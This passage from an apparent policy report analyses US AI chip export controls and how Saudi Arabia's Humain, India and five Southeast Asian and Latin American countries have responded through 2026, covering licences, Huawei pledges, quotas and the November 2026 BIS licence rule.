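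The government agreements came in November, during the crown prince's first visit to the United States since 2018. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes an AI memorandum that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The crown prince also raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. A day later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. According to the State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025), it covers supplying advanced chips and building data centres on Saudi land, with Saudi energy, to serve customers in the kingdom and abroad. The statement does not mention China, Huawei or monitoring.

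Humain announced much larger numbers during the visit. It planned to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Elon Musk's company xAI would get a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom, and 150,000 Nvidia chips would go into an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the plan.

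### What Humain had received by late 2026

The US licence covered about 6 per cent of the chips in Humain's headline figure.

| Step | Nvidia chips | Share of the announced total |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's announcement, November 2025 | up to 600,000 | 100% |
| US approval for Humain, November 2025 | equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | 6% |
| Humain's plan for new installations, October 2026 | about 27,000 | 4.5% |
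| Deliveries by early December 2026 | no published figure | unknown |

The actual shortfall is somewhat smaller than this comparison implies, because some of Humain's 600,000 chips were for sites in the United States, where they would need no export licence, and Humain's partners could apply for their own export licences for Saudi Arabia.

Humain quickly received at least part of its chip order, in December 2025, and some government services were reportedly using the new hardware, according to Just Security. The data centers took longer, and Amin had expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, Bloomberg reported in *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). In May 2026 Humain executives described ambitious plans on a prominent Saudi podcast but gave few specifics, and some listeners mocked them online.

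By September, more of the equipment was running. At LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference, Humain said that government bodies and companies were using a Humain cloud service built on Nvidia's B300 chips, and that AMD's MI355X chips were also serving customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). It also said Adobe had agreed to be the first global software company to move AI work onto Humain's systems, where Qualcomm chips would help it caption data. Humain, AMD and Cisco planned up to 250 megawatts more from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

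None of these announcements included a chip count. It is also unclear whether the AMD chips count toward Humain's limit of 35,000. The US Commerce Department set that limit in GB300 equivalents, which could cover chips from companies other than Nvidia, but Humain may have a separate licence for the AMD chips.

In October Humain and Nvidia announced the 27,000-chip plan, which would draw up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation was due to start in late 2026 with GB300-generation chips, followed in 2027 by Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed US customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts. That leaves 34 megawatts, or about 11,000 chips, for everyone else.

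The AWS project also looks smaller than it did. MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), from the Saudi technology ministry, gives the AI Zone up to 50 megawatts by 2028. Humain's October plan works out at 3.1 kilowatts per chip:

84 megawatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

50 megawatts ÷ 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 16,000 chips

AWS may add more later, but 16,000 is a long way from 150,000.

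Construction may now be a bigger obstacle than licensing. In October, Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea had only just begun in September. In November, a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips drawing 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies interprets the loans as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips.

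Humain's October plan is consistent with that, because its 27,000 chips are fewer than the 35,000 in the licence. The difference is effectively smaller, though, because each Vera Rubin chip would count as more than one GB300. Humain may also have cut its plans to match what it expected BIS to approve.

### Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei

Three weeks before the November approval, Amin gave the clearest Saudi statement about US security conditions. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that he was confident the United States would allow the sales because Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said.

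"In our case" limits the promise to Humain, the company Amin runs. He has no authority over ministries, telephone networks or Aramco. Even for Humain, a promise not to buy Huawei equipment does not cover other Chinese suppliers, Chinese AI models or Chinese customers who want to rent American chips. The other guarantees may cover some of these, but neither Humain nor the Commerce Department has published those guarantees.

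No public commitment binds the whole kingdom. The closest is the White House's phrase about "foreign influence", which concerns protecting American technology and does not require anyone to remove Chinese technology elsewhere. The memorandum's text does not appear to be public, so a confidential promise is possible. A broad one seems unlikely because the government has since openly welcomed Chinese technology companies.

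Humain also gave up less by making its promise than G42 did by breaking with Huawei. G42 had to remove working equipment, while Humain was only five months old and probably had little or none to remove. The promise is still some evidence, because breaking it would put Humain's American supply at risk.

### Chinese technology elsewhere in the kingdom

Huawei opened a cloud data centre in Riyadh in September 2023, mainly to support government services and Arabic AI, TechNode (2023) reported. It had announced a $400 million investment in its Saudi cloud business that February, according to Verdict. It had also opened a regional headquarters in Riyadh. The Saudi government had warned that after 2023 it would not sign contracts with foreign companies without one. In a release on PR Newswire, the kingdom's vice minister for communications called Huawei "a proud partner in our country's technological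 progress".

Huawei has since become an established government supplier. Saudi public bodies have been able to buy its cloud services directly since December 2024, and by early 2025 it had more than 1,000 customers in the kingdom, according to a company statement on Zawya. Mid-East.Info reports that it also holds the Saudi regulator's highest class of cloud licence. This information comes largely from Huawei and doesn't include how much AI computing power the company has in Riyadh. Its main Chinese rival, Alibaba, has offered cloud services there since 2022 through a joint venture with the state-controlled telecoms company STC.

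Humain's promise did not slow this business down. Two months later, in December 2025, Huawei gathered more than 150 Saudi partner companies at a Riyadh hotel, according to its press release, published by Al Bawaba as *Huawei Cloud's Rapidly Expanding Partner Ecosystem Accelerates Digital Transformation in Saudi Arabia* (2025). At LEAP in September 2026, the Saudi operator Mobily and BytePlus announced a joint investment of more than $150 million in cloud services. BytePlus belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) described the project as BytePlus's first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East and reported that Tencent was also investing in the kingdom. The technology ministry (MCIT) promoted the BytePlus deal in *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026), published the same day as its announcement about AWS.

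Fortune reported in November 2025 that Aramco was also using AI models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a company can run them on American chips on its own premises without sending data to China. Aramco's use of them is therefore weak evidence of whose chips it would buy. But if Aramco does own 49 per cent of Humain, one of Humain's two owners uses Chinese AI for some of its work while Humain avoids Huawei.

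### Separate systems or a reserve supplier

Saudi officials present the mix of American chips and Chinese suppliers as a strength. In July 2026 the technology minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, opened LEAP's first foreign edition in Hong Kong. He described the kingdom there as a link between the AI ecosystems of East and West, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia connects AI ecosystems between East and West, says minister* (2026). He was courting Asian investors, so the remark is weak evidence of policy.

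The kingdom seems to be keeping its American and Chinese suppliers separate rather than using one as a hedge against losing the other. Humain keeps American chips under American conditions, while Chinese companies sell to other Saudi customers from other data centres. Huawei opened its Riyadh site a month before the United States extended its chip controls to Saudi Arabia, so the kingdom can hardly have wanted it as insurance against those controls. BytePlus would also be a weak fallback, because ByteDance needs a US licence to install the most advanced American chips anywhere, and Mobily would need one to bring them into Saudi Arabia.

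The Chinese clouds could still become a partial hedge against the United States cutting off supplies. Huawei already has the licences, government contracts and local partners, so it could expand faster than a newcomer. Its weaker chips would be most useful for inference, so they would be a more realistic substitute if the kingdom mostly ran existing models, provided that Huawei could deliver enough of them. Just Security found that Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war with Iran. There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia has a Chinese alternative to Humain's American chips for training large models.

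In August 2026 Humain also announced a collaboration with the French AI company Mistral (2026), and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. These deals give the kingdom more choice of models and research partners, but they do not replace Nvidia's chips.

On this evidence, Saudi Arabia partly accepts the US conditions. Humain has accepted them for its own systems, but the government has not offered to extend them to the rest of the country. A large state purchase of Huawei AI chips would be much stronger evidence of hedging than anything reported so far.

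The November 2026 rule on remote access may make the separation harder to maintain. Its limits on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies cover data centres in any country, although Saudi Arabia is not among the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named in the rule. Humain and its suppliers now have to investigate who owns Humain's customers. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion.

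### Why Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's treatment

In July 2026 the UAE became the first Arab country in the favoured group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Saudi Arabia had not received the same status as of early December 2026. There is no public sign that it has asked, though a request could easily be private. Just Security expected it to ask, and thought a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel was unlikely to last.

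BIS has not explained the difference, but its reasons for promoting the UAE may help explain it. BIS cited Emirati help in the war with Iran, investment in the United States and the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, as Freifeld reported. Saudi Arabia has some comparable credentials. During the November 2025 visit it obtained a defence agreement, a promise of F-35 fighter jets and major non-NATO ally status, according to AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*. But its investment figure was a pledge, whereas BIS credited the UAE with investment already in place. The UAE's help in the war is probably the more important difference.

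The kingdom's Chinese suppliers are a less convincing explanation, because Huawei also sells cloud services in the UAE. Those suppliers may still have made US officials more cautious about Saudi Arabia, but BIS has not said so.

Humain could lose business because of the difference in status. Amazon and xAI can now bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence, which gives them a reason to choose Abu Dhabi over Riyadh. Humain is vulnerable because one American customer accounts for about 60 per cent of its October expansion.

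### Doubts in Washington and the replies

US critics of the Gulf sales worry about diversion and remote access. AGSI, a Washington think tank on the Gulf, reported that observers blamed the slow progress after May 2025 partly on China's role in the region and partly on resistance inside the US government. Fortune also pointed to Saudi Arabia's ties to China in defence technology. AGSI analyst Robert Mogielnicki asked whether the United States had kept Humain's allotment small to preserve its leverage. If so, the limit gives BIS a chance to check Humain's record before approving a larger sale.

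In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman argued for selling the chips because the United States needs partners abroad to build more computing power than China, and because sales keep the Gulf dependent on American technology. He considered 35,000 chips modest, since a gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000, but thought the approvals created a legal route for much larger sales. He still wanted the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements and set a delivery timetable.

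His argument is stronger against the worry that Saudi Arabia will turn to Chinese hardware than against the worry about remote access. Humain could buy only American chips and still rent them to a Chinese company, unless its unpublished licence terms forbid it.

Congress is divided. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership* praised the November 2025 agreements as good for jobs and national security, but a year later lawmakers from both parties were pressing for tighter chip laws. They had a new opportunity when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over a personal scandal in November 2026 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and the Republican chairman of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, wanted export controls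 in the annual defence bill. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 26 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fitch* (2026).

Before the reinstatement, Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals were secure because they were based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and checks on how buyers use the chips. Soliman's argument is weaker for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE, because the joint statement on the Saudi partnership doesn't promise a specific number of chips and Humain needs new US approval whenever it wants to go beyond its licence.

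## India: the response to proposed chip quotas and to dependence on US suppliers

Indian companies had never needed an approval like Humain's, because they could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ended that by putting India in the same middle tier as the Gulf states, even though India was in the favoured country group A:5.

### Objections to the middle tier

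Indian officials said little in public at first. "We are evaluating the impact," unnamed government sources said on 16 January, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, thought the controls "may not significantly impact India" in the short term, according to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India's AI & Tech Growth* (2025). But he thought uncertainty over licences could hold back large data centre projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips. He also noted, correctly as it turned out, that the 120 days before the rule took effect gave the incoming Trump administration time to change it.

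The Indian government was meanwhile asking the United States to ease the restrictions. Abhishek Singh, who ran its IndiaAI Mission, told Grover in *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs* that the two countries were discussing them.

India's complaint about its tier was reasonable, but BIS treated other A:5 countries the same way. It also put Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier, because it had drawn up a new and much shorter list of 18 allies. US officials did have some grounds for caution about India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped Russia a type of Dell server that holds Nvidia or AMD AI chips. There is no public sign that this case decided India's tier.

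*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) contains the fullest record of the objections, in its summary of an April 2025 meeting in New Delhi. TRUST is a technology partnership that Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump launched in February 2025, partly to build American AI infrastructure in India. The predominant Indian view at the meeting was that the rule would hinder the building of that infrastructure. Participants still considered the rule's purpose sound, but they wanted the US government to set the caps by population, AI use and "friendliness", and to simplify the compliance requirements, since most of the relevant companies already had safeguards against smuggling.

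So the participants objected to the size of the quota and the paperwork much more than to the aim of keeping chips from China. But they included US officials and companies, so the summary is only a rough guide to what the Indian government thought.

### What the quota would have allowed

The basic quota for a middle-tier country was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million over three years. The number of chips this allowed India depended heavily on the chip model.

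| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Basic quota | Quota with government assurances |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 44,000 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,000 | 26,000 |

An American chip executive at the April meeting put the figure for next-generation chips at roughly 17,000, which falls between the last two rows. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, doubted that India had the regulatory capacity to track a changing mix of chips against the ceiling, as the quota would have required.

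The quota was probably large enough for the government's own project, the IndiaAI Mission, which pays private cloud companies to offer cheap computing power to Indian researchers and start-ups. In January 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced a pool of more than 18,000 chips (*Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). Even if all of them had been H100s bought under the new rule, they would have used 36 per cent of the basic quota. The pool had grown to about 38,000 chips by the end of 2025, which would still have been within the quota. DIGITIMES reported an industry estimate from January 2025 that India's total computing power was equivalent to 25,000 advanced chips.

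The large private projects are another matter. At the 2.9 kilowatts per chip implied by G42's approval, the basic quota would have filled one modest data centre:

13,000 GB300s × 2.9 kilowatts ≈ 38 megawatts

Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, was reportedly planning 3,000 megawatts of data centre capacity at Jamnagar in Gujarat when BIS published the rule. Even as a national validated end user, Reliance could have obtained only about 84,000 GB300s by 2027. Those chips would use roughly 240 megawatts, or 8 per cent of the planned capacity.

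Chaudhuri and Mohanty also reported concern about American cloud companies already well established in India, which the rule would have barred from putting more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power there. Google announced a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, five months after BIS dropped the rule. Assuming the same power per chip, a gigawatt would power about 345,000 chips, or 26 times the basic quota.

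Chandak's assessment looks about right on these numbers. The quota would have done India little harm at its 2025 capacity, but it would have done a lot of harm to the expansion that Reliance and Google were planning. Nobody knows how much of that expansion the companies will build or how many AI chips they will put in it.

### What India has agreed since

On 7 February 2026 India and the United States published a framework for an interim trade agreement. According to the *United States-India Joint Statement* (Ministry of Commerce and Industry, 2026), they will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. India also intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years, but neither government gave a figure for the chips.

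The text mentions export controls once, in a promise to cooperate on them and on investment screening. It contains nothing about reporting chip counts, admitting inspectors, screening data-centre customers or removing Chinese equipment. India's firmest technology commitment was to eliminate licensing procedures that delay or limit imports of American computing and telecoms goods. This would make servers easier to sell in India but would not restrict where they go afterwards.

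Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) presented the deal as protection for India's AI plans after the previous year's scare. That protection is weak, because nothing in the text stops BIS from imposing a licence requirement on India. The agreement also remained unsigned in late 2026. IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted on 3 November that the White House had listed the deal as secured even though it was unsigned. Two weeks later India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the talks were nearly finished but the signing had to wait for a new US tariff system, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026). India was still pursuing the agreement on 27 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026).

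Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to build supply chains for AI outside China's control. India was not among its founding members in December 2025, but joined on 20 February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*).

The terms of the *Pax Silica Declaration* are loose. Members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and that they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export rules. India did not promise to adopt American rules, and the United States did not promise India any chips. Bhandari (2026) observed in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that membership carried no licensing requirements "yet".

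The two governments issued a bilateral statement alongside the declaration. In it, they said they intend to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI", according to the version printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, described the two initiatives as a collective rejection of "weaponised dependency", according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. He had China in mind, but Indians had already begun to worry about depending on American companies in the same way.

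### Nayara, Anthropic and the fear of a cut-off

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara, and the European Union had just sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services within days.

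Advocates of Indian software took the episode as proof that a foreign company could disable an important Indian business overnight without any Indian court or ministry having a say. They called for Indian cloud services and operating systems. Others could reply that the sanctions were European, that Nayara's ownership was unusual and that the company got its email back quickly. The government has since promoted the Indian software company Zoho, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, publicly switched to Zoho's office software that September. But the government had already chosen Zoho to run its official email in 2023, so the Nayara episode strengthened an existing policy.

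A larger interruption followed in June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration relaxed the controls about two weeks later and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 remained available only to the original members of a trusted-partner programme, which did not include India.

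India raised sudden export restrictions with US officials in Washington that month, during the second Pax Silica summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the technology ministry, said afterwards that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). He cautiously called this an "understanding" and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Patel 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). The spoken promise is hard to give much weight, because a US order had cut off Indian users of Fable 5 in the same month. Krishnan apparently did not rely on it either, since he also said that countries need "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply".

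His ministry began testing government software with other AI models, which he rated at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos 5's capability, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). Indian companies were considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen, two Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent system for trusted partners. The AI Diffusion Rule had offered published tiers of this kind, and India objected in 2025 to the tier it was assigned.

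These episodes give India less reason to avoid American chips than to avoid American online services. Microsoft can close an account and Anthropic can switch off a model within hours, but an Nvidia chip in an Indian data centre keeps working after a ban on new sales, as long as it has no remote controls. The owner would gradually lose access to repairs, software updates and replacements. Buying American chips and running downloaded models on them is a fairly sensible precaution for a country worried about sudden cut-offs, and it is close to what the IndiaAI Mission already pays for.

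### Chips designed and made in India

Vaishnaw set a more ambitious goal in February 2025, when he said that India might have its own high-end AI chip in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. According to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025), officials were considering starting from an existing design, either open-source or licensed. That would save years of work, though licensing a design could replace one foreign dependence with another.

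The finished designs so far are much simpler. In December 2025 C-DAC, a state research centre, presented DHRUV64, a general-purpose processor with two cores running at 1 gigahertz. It could control industrial machinery or telecoms equipment but is of no use for training AI models. Students have designed chips too, and Vaishnaw gave Modi a set of them in 2025. The state laboratory in Mohali that produced them, The Week's *We are moving from a consumer nation to a product nation* (2026) reported, works with 180-nanometre technology, which leading manufacturers introduced around 1999. (Smaller numbers mean newer technology and denser chips.)

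India's new commercial chip plants will not soon end its dependence on US AI chips. Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi assemble, package and test chips in India, using silicon that comes mostly from abroad. Tata's factory at Dholera, a joint project with the Taiwanese manufacturer PSMC, is designed to make the silicon itself, but with 28-nanometre and older technology. Nvidia's current AI chips need technology of about 4 nanometres.

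Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, gives an idea of what 28 nanometres can do. It ran at 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

92 × 8 = 736 TPP

A GB300, at about 60,000, has roughly 80 times as much. A modern design on the same technology might do several times better than Google's chip and could be useful for cameras, phones or small models, but nobody would train a leading model on it. An Indian company that wanted a competitive AI chip would have to order it from a manufacturer such as TSMC, which is also subject to US export controls.

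Vaishnaw has also discussed a "sovereign" Indian chip with Nvidia. According to Storyboard18's *Ashwini Vaishnaw holds talks with Nvidia on sovereign GPU development in India*, the talks covered the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer that runs AI models without an internet connection. He suggested using it in railways, ships and hospitals. It is rated at up to one petaflop (1,000 trillion operations per second), about a fifteenth of Nvidia's rating for a single GB300. Working offline protects it from a cut-off like Nayara's, but India would still be buying it from Nvidia.

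American help with Indian manufacturing has been modest. In September 2024, a US government fund began a partnership with India's semiconductor programme, starting with a study of the industry. By May 2026 the study appeared to be finished, but neither government had said what money or projects would follow, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

### Why China is a poor fallback

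Saudi Arabia can turn to Huawei for some of its cloud services, but India would find that much harder, for reasons that predate the US chip controls. Twenty Indian soldiers died fighting Chinese troops in the Galwan valley, on the disputed Himalayan border, in June 2020. The Indian government banned TikTok within weeks and required companies from neighbouring countries to register before bidding for public contracts. It left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, and since June of that year telecoms operators have had to buy new network equipment from sources the government trusts. In April 2025 the government also began requiring security tests for internet-connected cameras, a market in which Chinese suppliers were strong.

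India's relations with China have improved since a border agreement in October 2024, but distrust remains, partly because Pakistan used Chinese weapons against India in May 2025. An Indian minister could defend buying cheap Chinese electronics more easily than running a government AI service on Huawei chips.

Bhandari expects that if India excludes Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it will make that decision itself, as it did with Huawei, and "not at the behest of Washington". He also expects India to keep hedging against heavy dependence on the United States. He thinks some Indian companies would choose Chinese hardware for its low price if they could get it. At present they mostly can't, because US controls have left Chinese manufacturers short of chips and busy with demand at home.

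India's other suppliers offer little protection against US restrictions. Bhandari says India's computing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own processors, and BIS can restrict both. The downloaded Chinese models run on those same chips. India is therefore hedging fairly seriously in software, where it has alternatives to American products, but hardly at all in advanced chips.

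### The monitoring question

There is no public evidence that the United States has asked India to accept the monitoring it imposed on G42 and Humain. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest by setting security terms for validated companies. Sahu and Rao expected smaller Indian data-centre operators to struggle to meet its cybersecurity standard. BIS dropped the rule before anyone had to comply. Since then, most chip exports to India have needed no licence to which BIS could attach conditions.

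India's objections in 2025 are therefore poor evidence that it would refuse monitoring. It has accepted American checks on other technology. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it a more powerful Cray supercomputer, but sold it a lesser model for weather forecasting, under safeguards against military use. In 2009 India agreed with the United States on terms for monitoring its use of American weapons, despite domestic complaints about sovereignty. BIS also keeps an export control officer in New Delhi. This doesn't prove that Reliance would hand over a customer list, but a government that lets US officials check on its American weapons would probably consider similar terms for chips if it could buy enough of them.

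India has agreed to cooperate only in general terms, and has given up little to do so. Joining Pax Silica did not require it to cancel a Chinese contract or open a data centre to inspectors. The United States has also had less reason to press India, which had already restricted Huawei in its telephone networks and has offered American companies good terms. Business Standard (2026) reported that the 2026 budget gave foreign companies that set up new data centres in India a tax break until 2047.

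The November 2026 rule is the first US measure that might change this. India is not among the five countries whose chip imports now need licences. Ryan Fedasiuk, a US technology analyst, said that BIS chose the four in Southeast Asia because they had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) described the rule's worldwide limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which cover Indian data centres as well as Humain's. Few Indian data centres are likely to have big Chinese tenants, so most should be able to comply cheaply. Compliance would be harder if a Singaporean or Emirati customer had Chinese owners, because the Indian operator would have to investigate a company in a third country to satisfy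 a US rule.

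## The November 2026 licence rule and the responses of Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Until November 2026, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could import advanced AI chips as freely as Indian companies still can. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that with an interim final rule, effective 19 November, that requires licences for chips going to the five countries. The rule also requires licences for data centres anywhere outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS put the text on public display on 16 November, so buyers had three days' notice and could comment only after the rule was in force.

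The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Foreign governments usually take complaints about export controls to BIS, but it may not have the last word on this rule.

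### What needs a licence

| | Licence for the five countries | Licence for data centres with Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country get more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Where it applies | The five countries, plus any the Commerce Secretary adds | Any country outside the United States |
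| Main exclusion | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files reports | Commercial recommender systems |
| Start date | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing services |

BIS said it imposed the country licences because the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so India could still join the list.

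The exclusion for American companies gives them a large advantage. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, as long as the supplier files the reports, which Stan says are monthly. Singtel, Singapore's national telecoms company, needs a licence for the same chips there. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a two-tier environment. The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured American operators, but it limited how much of their computing power they could put in any one country.

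The exclusion for American companies covers only the country licences. If Microsoft wanted to rent more than the threshold amount to Alibaba from its Singapore site, it would still need a data-centre licence, like anyone else.

Recommender systems choose which products or videos a user sees next. BIS exempted them because it thought they posed less of a security threat than training advanced models. Garekar gives the Singaporean company Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as examples of businesses that could benefit. But the exemption is only from the data-centre requirement, so Sea would apparently still need a country licence to bring new chips into Singapore.

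The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which would bar exporters from supplying them with controlled American goods without a licence.

### The threshold in chips and racks

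The 12,000,000 TPP figure is a total for all the chips that the Chinese customers can use. For the two best-known generations of Nvidia chip, it works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

H100s usually come eight to a server, so 760 of them fill 95 servers, or about 24 racks with four servers each. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. Two of these racks total about 8.6 million TPP and need no data-centre licence, but three total about 13 million and need one.

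The threshold of 200 GB300s is very small for a commercial data centre. At the 2.9 kilowatts per chip implied by G42's approval, that many chips would use about 0.6 megawatts, while Humain is planning sites of 100 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year with only a notice to BIS.

It still leaves room for some serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used H800s, which compute as fast as H100s but have slower connections between chips. With 760 of them, the same training would take about five months:

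2,800,000 hours ÷ 760 chips ÷ 24 ≈ 154 days

A Chinese laboratory willing to wait could therefore train a model of that size without exceeding the threshold, although the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power.

Before the rule, Nvidia had set its own, much looser limit. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers. In a data centre with 10,000 GB300s, that would leave up to 4,900 for Chinese customers. Under the BIS rule, the owner needs a licence once Chinese customers have more than 200, or 2 per cent.

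An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them over a network. The law firm advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers, and suggested that companies comment on how BIS adds sites together.

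### Changes of use and the February deadline

A data centre may need a licence long after its chips have arrived. Suppose a Thai company imports 1,000 GB300s under a licence to serve Thai banks, then six months later rents 300 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory:

300 × 60,000 = 18,000,000 TPP

The company now needs another licence even though no chip has moved, because US export rules count a change in an item's use within the same country as a transfer that BIS can control. The requirement also applies to later owners who took no part in the original purchase.

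An exporter needs the data-centre licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects exporters and data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Nvidia quickly warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to Morales (2026) in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

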